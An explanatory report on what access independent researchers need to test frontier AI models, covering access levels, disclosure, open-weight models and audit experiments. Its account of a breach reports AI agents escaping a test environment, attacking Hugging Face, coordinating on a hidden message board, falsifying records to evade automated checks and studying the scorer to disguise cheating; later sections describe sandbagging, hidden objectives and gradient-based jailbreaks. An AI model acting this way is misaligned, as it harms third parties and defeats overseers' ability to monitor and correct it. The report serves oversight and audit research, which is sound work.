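# Access to data and models for independent AI safety testing and research

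## What do outside researchers need access to, and who controls it?

Independent AI safety testers examine AI systems built by companies they do not work for. They might test whether a model will help someone break into a computer network, or check whether a company's account of its own tests is accurate. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Nearly everything a tester would want to examine is on the servers of the company that made the model, including the model itself, its training data, and records of how people use it. In this field, "access" means whatever part of this an outsider can see or work with.

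Many kinds of people and organizations seek access to AI models and data. Academics want to study how models behave and publish what they find. Nonprofits such as METR, which measures what AI agents can do, test models by agreement with the developers. Some companies pay evaluators to test their models, and a few evaluators, known as embedded evaluators, work within the company with access to some of its internal systems. Journalists mostly start with the public product. Governments have their own testers, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

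AI companies control most of this access and grant it largely as they see fit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues observed in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. When a developer does provide more access, it usually does so through a one-off contract whose terms are rarely public, and it can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Large online platforms control other data, such as records of what their ranking algorithms show users. Public bodies hold a smaller amount, including the results of government tests. They also occasionally build models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

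### How a model comes into being

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that together turn an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over 100 independent experts helped to write, describes several stages in making a model, and each stage produces something that a researcher may later want.

The developer first collects training data (text, images and other material, much of it from the internet) and removes duplicates and some of the harmful content. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and whenever it makes a mistake an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result is a "base model" with broad knowledge and little else. Post-training then shapes its behavior. Engineers fine-tune the model by training it further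 on a smaller set of chosen examples, or they reward the answers that human raters prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Much of a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from this stage. Finally, the developer builds a product around the model, with a chat window, perhaps web search, and filters that block harmful questions or replies.

A developer releasing a model either publishes the weights for anyone to download or keeps them on its own machines. If it keeps them, the public uses the model through a chat page or an API, which lets programs send requests to the model and receive its replies. A query runs the model without changing its weights, and the company may log it.

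Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the same report, so a university cannot build its own to study. Outsiders know least about the models that companies use internally and have not released.

### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses three terms from software testing and adds two new ones to describe kinds of access. With **black-box access**, a researcher can send inputs and read outputs but can't see inside the model. That is enough to ask the model several hundred questions about chemical weapons and count how many it answers.

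**Grey-box access** adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each word it might write next. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a dangerous multiple-choice question one time in a hundred. A tester who sees only the replies could ask 100 times and still have a 37 percent chance of never seeing the right answer (0.99 to the power of 100). With the probabilities, the tester can see the 1 percent after asking once. This works best for short answers. If a model reasons at length before it replies, the probability depends on the reasoning it produced in that run, so the tester still has to ask repeatedly.

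**White-box access** lets researchers inspect a model's weights and its activations, which are the values the model computes as it handles a particular input. This makes gradient-based attacks possible, in which researchers calculate which small changes to a prompt would most raise the probability of a forbidden reply, make those changes, and repeat until the reply appears. With only black-box access, they have to search for such prompts by trial and error. Casper and colleagues also coined the term "de facto white-box" access, which means that researchers can run any such calculation on the model indirectly but cannot copy its weights. They class it as grey-box access that is very close to white-box.

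**Outside-the-box access** covers information about how the company developed and deployed the model: training data, source code, documentation, and the findings of internal tests. For example, a researcher who can search the training data can check whether it contains questions from a published test. If it does, a high score on that test might reflect memorization more than skill.

Of these four kinds of access, the first three each build on the one before, but the fourth is separate. Casper and colleagues listed the techniques that each kind permits, and even full white-box access does not permit any evaluation of the training data, so a researcher can have all of a model's weights without knowing what data it was trained on.

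Researchers also draw the lines between black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as a white-box technique, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies fine-tuning on the researcher's own data as grey-box access. It also classifies access to "helpful-only" models, which have no safety training, as black-box, because the tester still only sends queries. The public therefore learns little from a company's announcement of "grey-box access" until the company lists what the tester could do.

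### The data around the model

For policy research, the records often matter more than the model. Five kinds of records come up repeatedly, and each is relevant to both sorts of question.

| Kind of data | A safety question it could answer | A policy question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training data: the material from which the model learned | Did dangerous technical material get past the developer's filters? | Did the developer use copyrighted works or personal information without permission? |
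| Usage data: what people and programs ask a deployed model, and what it answers | How does the model reply to users who talk about harming themselves? | In which occupations are people handing work over to AI? |
| Evaluation transcripts: full records of test runs | Did the model fail a dangerous task because it lacked the skill, or because the test was a poor one? | Should a regulator accept the company's claim that a model is safe to release? |
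| Incident records: reports of misuse, security breaches and malfunctions | Which safeguards fail repeatedly, and in what circumstances? | Does the law need to require incident reports, and of what kind? |
| Internal documents: risk assessments, safety policies, records of decisions | Did staff know of a fault before release? | Does the company follow the safety commitments it has published? |

Companies publish little of this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average was about 41, down from 58 the year before. Some of that fall probably comes from the team replacing 55 of the 100 indicators, making others stricter and adding companies. Developers disclosed least about training data, computing power, usage and the effects of that usage. No company adequately disclosed how far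 its training data overlap with the tests on which it reports results, which is the check described above. IBM scored 95, so near-complete disclosure is possible, at least for a firm that sells mainly to other businesses. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36.

An index of this kind measures what the public can read. A company may show an evaluator much more in confidence, which raises the question of how much the evaluator needs to see.

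### From researchers' complaints to access levels

Much of the current thinking about what access outside researchers need goes back to *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023). Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 AI researchers and reviewed 66 safety papers to see what each line of work required. They sorted access into five groups: sampling from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and a "meta" group that covers training data, snapshots taken during training, and sets of related models that differ in one respect, such as size.

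Of the 37 papers by company researchers, 26 studied only models that the researchers' own organization had built. Of the 18 by academics, one did; ten used open models, five used an API and two used a mixture. The search began with the publications of five AI developers and research groups, so the overall proportions are weak evidence about the field, but the difference between the two groups is hard to attribute to where the search began.

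In the interviews, seven researchers, all mainly at universities, said that the access they could get determined which projects they took on. Eight complained of missing information about the models they studied. Bucknall and Trager give the example of one author who attributed a model's odd behavior to training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the model had probably never had such training. Several interviewees thought that plain sampling would be enough for many tests of capability and safety, at least for now, while those who study the inner workings of models needed nearly full access.

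Bucknall and Trager's remedy was a "research API". This is a form of structured access, which means controlled access that lets researchers run specified studies without receiving a copy of the model or data. Researchers could use the API to see output probabilities, fine-tune models, work with families of related models, and learn more about how the developer trained them. Old versions would stay available so that others could repeat a study.

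Charnock and colleagues focused on dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could, for example, assist a cyberattack or the making of a weapon. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which AI companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but leaves the word largely undefined. To help define it, they distinguished three things that earlier discussions had tended to conflate.

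Outside researchers' access varies in three ways. The first is the depth of access to the model, which ranges from none before release to white-box access. The second is information about the model's training data, deployment set-up, internal test results and safeguards. Disclosure on each of these four can be minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For training data, the developer names the topics and sources it excluded at the minimal level, gives the share of material with both harmless and dangerous uses at the substantial level, and lets the evaluator run controlled searches of the dataset at the comprehensive level. The third is time. With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run only existing tests, and they find the obvious faults. Designing a new test, or repeating one that broke, takes longer.

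Charnock and colleagues then combined the three into access levels, each of which includes the one before.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the company discloses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it before release, with filters on or off; query helpful-only versions and snapshots from training; read its written reasoning | Topics in and left out of the training data; the standing instructions given to the model; summary statements about internal tests; how the safeguards work | At least 20 business days |
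| AL2 | Fine-tune it on the evaluator's own data; read output probabilities; change how the model selects words; see what the filters flag | How the company ran its internal tests; the settings of the deployed product | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Inspect activations and gradients; fine-tune it toward goals the evaluator defines; examine the filters directly | A detailed breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

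They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for a significant jump in capability, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the result. They also match the levels to three standards in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. This matching is their own reading of the Code, which they say is open to interpretation.

In January 2026, practice only partly matched the scheme. AL1 is supposed to describe what good companies already do, but outside evaluators had about a week with each of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. AL2 had more precedent, since OpenAI and Anthropic had given the British and American government institutes several versions of their filters and details of known weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues found no public evidence that outsiders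 had tried white-box methods on a closed model, but they consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies.

More of one kind of access does not reliably make up for less of another. Extensive documentation is of little use to an evaluator who has only five days to read it. Output probabilities can save some time by reducing the number of runs a test needs. But an evaluator who can only send queries may not find a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behavior), even with the whole dataset.

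The scheme is built for testing models and is less useful for learning how a company behaves. Brundage and colleagues start with the company's behavior and envision auditors who would also interview staff, read governance records and see how the company divides its computing power between teams. They grade audits on a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the auditor must still take on the company's word, and they placed the best work of early 2026 at the lowest level.

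### What open-weight models change

Some developers publish their models' weights, so researchers can study them without asking for access. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models, Moonshot AI's Kimi), from open-source models, which also come with their training data and code (OLMo from the research institute Ai2, EleutherAI's Pythia). Anyone with the hardware can run white-box tests on either kind, fine-tune away the safety training to see how the model behaves without it, and repeat the experiment on the same weights a year later. But one of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees could not use open models for a fine-tuning project because the largest ones were too costly and complicated to fine-tune.

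The weights do not reveal the training data, however, and most developers of open-weight models withhold it. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found none that included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. In the transparency index, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, below the mean for all companies, even though each had an open flagship model. Usage data is even harder to obtain. When people run a downloaded model on their own machines, nobody holds a full record of what they ask it, and the developer has at most the logs of its own website and API.

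The strongest models also remain closed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. On December 3, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo 177 days behind. The lag is longer in hacking skills, where outside testing matters a great deal. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October. The UK institute estimated four to seven months, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August.

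How much an open model's lag of a few months matters depends on the study. In 2023, one of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees called the best downloadable models borderline viable for research on certain high-level behaviors, because smaller models did not show those behaviors at all. This is much less of a problem now, and a researcher developing a new inspection method can do so perfectly well on Kimi. But someone who needs to know whether a closed model released last week makes hacking easier cannot wait for an open model to catch up. Testing the open model later would not answer the question either, because it has different weights and lacks the filters that the closed company runs around its own model.

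## What can outside researchers add to the companies' own tests?

AI companies test their own models, usually with more staff, more computing power and deeper access than any outsider has. Some also invite outsiders to test. OpenAI says it does so to validate its safety claims, guard against blind spots and be more open about what its models can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is more cautious. It supports outside assessment "in appropriate contexts", where such assessment may build confidence in a safety claim or supplement a company's own expertise.

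Many researchers want outside testing to happen routinely, whether or not the company thinks it appropriate. Their argument has four premises, and there is a reasonable objection to each.

### The case for independence

A company has an interest in how its own tests turn out, because a bad result can delay a release or attract a regulator. The employees who would report a bad result work for the people it would hurt. Brundage and colleagues point out that self-assessment has a poor record in many other industries. They add that people who read a company's published results can rarely tell whether it softened or withheld the bad ones. Even an honest team with a deadline may stop looking for problems once the results are good enough.

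But companies also have good reasons to find faults early, and outside evaluators have interests of their own. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reviewed the independence guidelines of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organizations, and found that their check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman also argued that evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to be lenient, which no conflict-of-interest policy can remove. His earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), traced staff who had moved between AI companies and evaluators, and money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much of the work on AI risk. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported in September that some evaluators had already come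 under attack for their ties to that movement.

If these complaints are right, an evaluator who wants to be invited back will be too lenient, while one whose funders are alarmed about AI may be too harsh. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that frontier companies not own or govern their evaluators or do other significant business with them. It also asks that payment not depend on the findings and that evaluators keep full editorial control. But evaluators who meet all of these conditions may still need the company's goodwill to get in next time, unless they have a right of access that the company cannot withdraw.

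Readers could allow for an evaluator's or a company's leanings if someone else could repeat the test, but usually nobody can. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) noted that developers cite internal red teaming (deliberate attempts by staff to make a model misbehave) when advertising their models' safety, but do not release evaluations that others could reproduce. That July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) urged Google DeepMind to publish test results for models without their safety guardrails, and xAI to publish the evaluations it had carried out.

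In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature for the risk that a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies do not make structured claims about this risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. There is also no settled method for measuring it, and when a model does well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught it to game the test.

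Companies can reply that some tests are too sensitive to share. A test of whether a model can help build a weapon may itself contain dangerous instructions, and a published test can end up in the next model's training data. These are good reasons to keep the questions from the public, but weaker reasons to keep them from every outsider. Brundage and colleagues suggest an approach used in other fields. A few members of the audit team read the sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The public gets a summary or a redacted report, and the full version goes to the board and sometimes to a regulator. This lets a second team check the work, although the public has to trust that team.

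Outside researchers can also supply expertise that the companies lack. People ask frontier models about medicine, law, virology and many other subjects, and no company employs specialists in all of them. OpenAI uses outsiders for subjects such as biosecurity and has experts try the model on real tasks from their own fields. Outside testers may also find problems that a company with a large safety team has missed. OpenAI and Anthropic looked for such problems in the summer of 2025 by running safety tests on each other's publicly available models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025).

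One objection to outside testing is that company staff know the models best and competent evaluators are few. Most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies, according to an article in Fortune (2026) that favors independent verification. Brundage and colleagues count increasing the number of auditors without a drop in quality among the field's most urgent problems. The objection is largely right for tests that depend on knowing how a company trained a model or set it up, and an outsider who runs them without the company's help will waste time and make mistakes. It is much weaker for tests that depend on knowledge of a subject such as virology, because a virologist can judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work even without knowing how the model was trained.

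The last premise is that public decisions need evidence that the regulated company does not control. Safety testing currently depends on companies volunteering to work with outside evaluators, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). A writer in Tech Policy Press objected to a White House plan for reviewing models because the companies under review would help design the working group. The Fortune article argues that insurers also need a trusted source outside the companies to judge catastrophic AI risks.

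Regulators in other fields also use evidence from the companies they regulate. Drug makers pay for the trials of their own drugs, but regulators set rules for those trials and can inspect the records. AI companies mostly decide for themselves which questions to ask, which tests to run and which records to show others. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments have enough technical expertise, or can move fast enough, to do all the testing alone.

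### Problems that outsiders found

Outsiders do find problems. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) covers 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations since March 2023. It counts 1,120 findings about frontier models and classes 211 of them as adverse findings that concern an identifiable model or developer and might be a credible safety hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks.

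Showing that a company missed a problem is harder, because outsiders seldom see the results of its own tests. For example, The Decoder reported in July 2026 that METR had documented dozens of incidents of AI misbehavior across all the major AI companies. The companies may already have known about some of them.

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, is a clearer case because there is a record of who knew what and when. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. Hundreds of these agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the dates. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out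 whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert went off at OpenAI on July 19, and on July 20 the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

Hugging Face had no access to OpenAI's models or records, but its own systems revealed an intrusion that OpenAI's monitoring had not flagged to the staff running the test. OpenAI had also had warnings. It investigated an outage on July 4, found that agents had compromised an internal software repository, believed it had fixed the problem, and resumed training, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Two days after the fix, the agents had found another way to communicate. Hugging Face was a victim rather than a tester, so the case is better evidence for the value of outside records than of outside tests.

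A second discovery, about the agents' motive, did depend on material from OpenAI. In July, OpenAI reported that the agents had broken in to steal the solutions to their test, as The Decoder noted. Outside investigators then read the agents' written reasoning and concluded, in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass off their cheating as legitimate. That is arguably more worrying, since agents that study how to deceive a scorer might do the same to other forms of oversight. The evidence is somewhat mixed, though. Of 100 agents that joined at the peak, about 60 percent seemed to be after the scorer and roughly 30 percent after solutions or other agents' records, and the investigators had no time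 to check these classifications closely.

### Six days at OpenAI's offices

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) call theirs the sole external investigation of the breach, although Hugging Face published its own account, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate key findings. Goyal and colleagues also note that the law did not require a report of the breach.

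OpenAI and the investigators agreed on the terms on July 29. OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed the day before for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behavior. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyze the data.

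The plan was for the investigators to spend two days on the premises. They began with about 80 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning, and OpenAI soon added about 200 more. OpenAI selected all the transcripts. The investigators also received the contents of a message board that the agents had improvised. They could ask for further data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. Over the whole investigation, they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

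On August 3, the investigators proposed a broader set of data that would let them check whether they had seen all the relevant activity. They offered to proceed without it if they could state the limitation, and OpenAI chose this option because assembling the data would take a lot of time. During a second visit on August 5 and 6, the investigators randomly selected 100 messages from the board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the investigators' transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity.

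OpenAI then invited the researchers back for August 15 and 16 and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, including some they already had. It had selected these with a simple search rule, which it disclosed. This time the researchers could match 99 of 100 random messages to at least a likely author among the agents in the set. They estimated that they now had a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board. If the investigation had ended after the two days first planned, its conclusions would have been based on less than a third of the evidence.

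The outsiders' lack of background also led to a mistake. Until the third visit, they thought a word that appeared throughout the messages referred to a stage in one of the agents' projects, when it was actually an agent's name.

METR published the report on August 26, with these answers to the seven questions.

| Question | What the investigators found |
|---|---|
| Which models took part? | About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI said it had not meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its hacking filters off. |
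| What instructions did the agents have? | To solve hacking tasks by one specified method only. |
| What happened, and in what order? | The main message board started on July 8 and the attack on Hugging Face grew from July 10 and 11. Activity fell on July 12, when many agents' runs ended. |
| How did the agents reason? | Many recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. None tried to alert a human. |
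| Did they conceal their actions? | Yes, mainly from automated checks. At least 96 transcripts contained falsified records, all apparently small trials. |
| Did they work together? | Yes. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. |
| Did the test contribute? | Yes. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of its targets were impossible to break into by the permitted method, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat. |

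This was much more than the public had known. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) noted that one or two agents were earlier believed to be involved. OpenAI published its own 37-page report the same day. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi (2026) wrote that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what was already known, while the outside report astonished him. OpenAI's report also covered matters that the outside investigators could not, including the days after the attack and the company's planned remedies.

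The agreed terms excluded most of what someone would need to know to prevent a repeat. The investigators did not examine how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry or its remedies. The agents continued to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure after July 13, but the terms excluded that activity too.

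The investigators also could not query the research model behind most of the attack. With access, they could, for example, have given the same agents only solvable tasks to see whether the agents still attacked. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. This may well have been a sensible precaution, but it meant that the investigators studying what the agents had done could not run experiments to find out why.

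The investigators were also short of time. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They did not notice it lying, but they were not confident that they would have.

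OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased others. It also removed some context about how the research model was trained and used. The investigators stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. This is useful because readers at least know that the investigators assessed each cut.

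The investigators also acknowledged the pressure that Bak-Coleman describes. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators wrote that they knew a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They said this affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims. The findings on the seven questions are therefore probably sound, but the investigators' praise for OpenAI's openness deserves more caution.

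### What policy work needs

A safety test measures what a model can do, or how it behaves under chosen conditions. Lawmakers also need to know who uses AI, for what, and with what harm. Suppose a test finds that a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in one of every 1,000 conversations about self-harm. If people have 10,000 such conversations a week, the chatbot gives about ten dangerous replies. If they have ten million, it gives about 10,000. The test result is the same in both cases, so even a researcher with white-box access to the model would need usage data to know which is real.

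Harm is even harder to measure because it happens outside the product. A company's logs contain the reply but rarely what the person did next. Goyal and colleagues mention a wave of lawsuits over harms linked to chatbots. These can establish what happened to particular people, but not how common such harm is or what those people would have done without a chatbot. To estimate that, researchers would have to link usage to health or school records, or follow users and similar non-users over time, and tests of a model can't replace these studies.

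Businesses that use AI, rather than the frontier companies, hold much of the relevant evidence. Miriam Vogel, who heads the nonprofit EqualAI, told Axios that most people encounter AI through banks, social media platforms, news organizations and other such businesses. A researcher who wants to know whether a bank's system treats two groups of applicants differently needs the bank's records of applications and decisions, even if the underlying model has been thoroughly tested.

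Policymakers also need to know how companies respond to warnings. The Belfer Center paper examined 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86 percent, it found no specific and proportionate fix that the company had publicly credited to the finding. The count would miss any problems that companies fixed quietly, but outsiders cannot tell those from problems left unfixed. Governments did little with the findings either. The paper found some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

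## How much does deeper access improve a test?

Companies and outside evaluators disagree about how much an evaluator needs to see. While lobbying over a draft of the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues quote this claim, call it unsubstantiated, and argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. They explain why deeper access should help but do not measure by how much.

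### What queries can miss

Their main reason is that a language model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could try. A tester has to guess which ones matter, and will probably miss a fault, such as a backdoor, that only an unusual input triggers. Testers can find faults by querying the model, but no finite number of queries can rule out a fault unless they assume something about how the model responds to untried inputs.

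Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to show how deeper access can strengthen a test. Suppose an auditor wants to show that a model does not slant its answers to suit a user's politics. An auditor who can only query the model can only collect conversations in which it didn't slant its answers. With access to the model's activations, the auditor can also train a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) to guess from them whether the user is a conservative or a liberal. If the classifier can't tell, the activations probably don't encode the user's politics, in which case the model can't be tailoring its answers to them. This is stronger evidence, although a better classifier might still succeed.

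A tester who can only send queries also can't always tell which part of a product produced a response. When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the model may have refused or a separate filter may have blocked the reply, and the difference matters if someone steals the model without the filter. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't settle the question, because models' stated reasons often don't match what produced the answer. Fine-tuning on a small number of new examples can undo almost all of a model's safety training, so a tester who can't fine-tune the model doesn't see what harmful behavior a determined user could restore.

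For attacks, the line between kinds of access is less sharp. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who developed a prompt on an open-weight model, where they could calculate gradients, and then tried it on the closed models. This is good evidence that gradients are useful, and it also means that outsiders can get some of the benefit of white-box access without asking the company for anything.

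In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's design without its weights, and the finished model. The same data and procedure can produce models that behave quite differently, so an auditor has to examine the finished model to learn how the system will act. Cen and Alur therefore treat black-box access to the finished model as the minimum for almost any audit, and say that what else the auditor needs depends on the audit's purpose. They compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, whereas an auditor with the weights can also inspect every component.

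Records of how a company built a system can reveal problems that testing the system's behavior would not. Around 2017, one formula behind Facebook's news feed gave "reactions" five times the weight of a "like", which amplified emotional posts. Cen and Alur note that Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and that the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the formula could have asked about the weighting much sooner.

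### Hunting for planted faults

One way to measure the value of access is to plant a fault in a model and see who finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective, a form of reward hacking (doing whatever earns a high score in training, whether or not the developers wanted it), and trained the model to conceal it. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). According to Goyal and colleagues, access to the model's weights and training data led to success, while the team with only API access failed.

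The result fits the argument for deeper access, but it is weak evidence because only one team worked without the weights. If access made no difference and one team failed by bad luck, there was still a one in four chance that it would be the API team. That team also lacked the training data, so the result doesn't show whether it needed the weights or the data. In a second game, Taylor and colleagues (2025) also found that black-box access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests.

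Human auditors are scarce, and each can play such a game only once because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering every user or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained all 56 not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended every run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

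With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58 percent. With this tool, a helper model wrote many varied openings, the model under test continued each one as plain text outside the usual chat format, and the agent read the results. White-box tools did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four points on the models trained hardest not to confess. One tool, which altered the activations to make the model more honest, cut the overall rate to 22.3 percent. The altered models often claimed faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on those.

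Activations may be more useful than these results suggest. The agent often ignored good evidence or drew the wrong conclusion from it, so a better investigator might do much more with the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues also planted the behaviors by narrow fine-tuning, and they warn that faults that arise more diffusely in ordinary training may be harder to find. The best black-box tools need more access than a public chat page provides. They need an interface that lets the tester write the start of the model's reply or drop the chat format, and a company can withhold that interface just as it can withhold the weights.

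For small models, an auditor may need only queries. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained models to predict the outcomes of stroke patients from 25 facts about each patient. They planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, for example by making the model understate the risk for one group. GPT-6 Astra could only send inputs to the models and read the predictions, yet it found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. When it could also see the weights of two unflawed models, its descriptions of them hardly improved, from 0.947 to 0.951 on a scale where 1 means the description reproduces the model's predictions exactly.

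It also raised many false alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60 percent failed the check, mostly because the irregularity was real but too small to count. Even so, the experiment is a fair counterexample to a general rule that black-box audits fail. With 25 inputs, an auditor can cover the possibilities quite well. Casper and colleagues say nobody can do this with a language model.

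### Varying access, data and computing power together

An auditor with shallow access might make up for it with more data or more computing power. Goyal and colleagues tested this in November 2026 by varying all three at once.

They used a "probe" instead of human auditors. A probe is a small neural network that receives some information from the model under test and returns a verdict. They trained it on examples where they knew the right verdict, then scored it on examples that were not in its training data.

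Access meant how much of the model the probe could read. A neural network processes an input in a series of layers, each of which computes a set of activations and passes them to the next. At the lowest level of access, the probe read only the final output. At the next, it also read the score or the word probabilities behind that output. Goyal and colleagues then added the hidden layers, which lie between input and output, one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output. Data meant the number of queries to the model. Computing power meant the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, in the probe.

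| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the probe | How differently does the model treat two groups? | Does the reported answer belong to the query? | Is the reply a lie? |
| Models under test | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Between 1 and 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
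| Parameters in the probe | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

Researchers ran every combination of access depth and number of queries 64 times, with different random choices, and looked for combinations that did equally well. For example, if 1,000 queries with shallow access worked as well as 100 with deep access, an auditor could substitute one for the other.

For the fairness task, they measured how far the probe's estimate was from the truth. For the other two tasks, which require a yes-or-no answer, they used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1.

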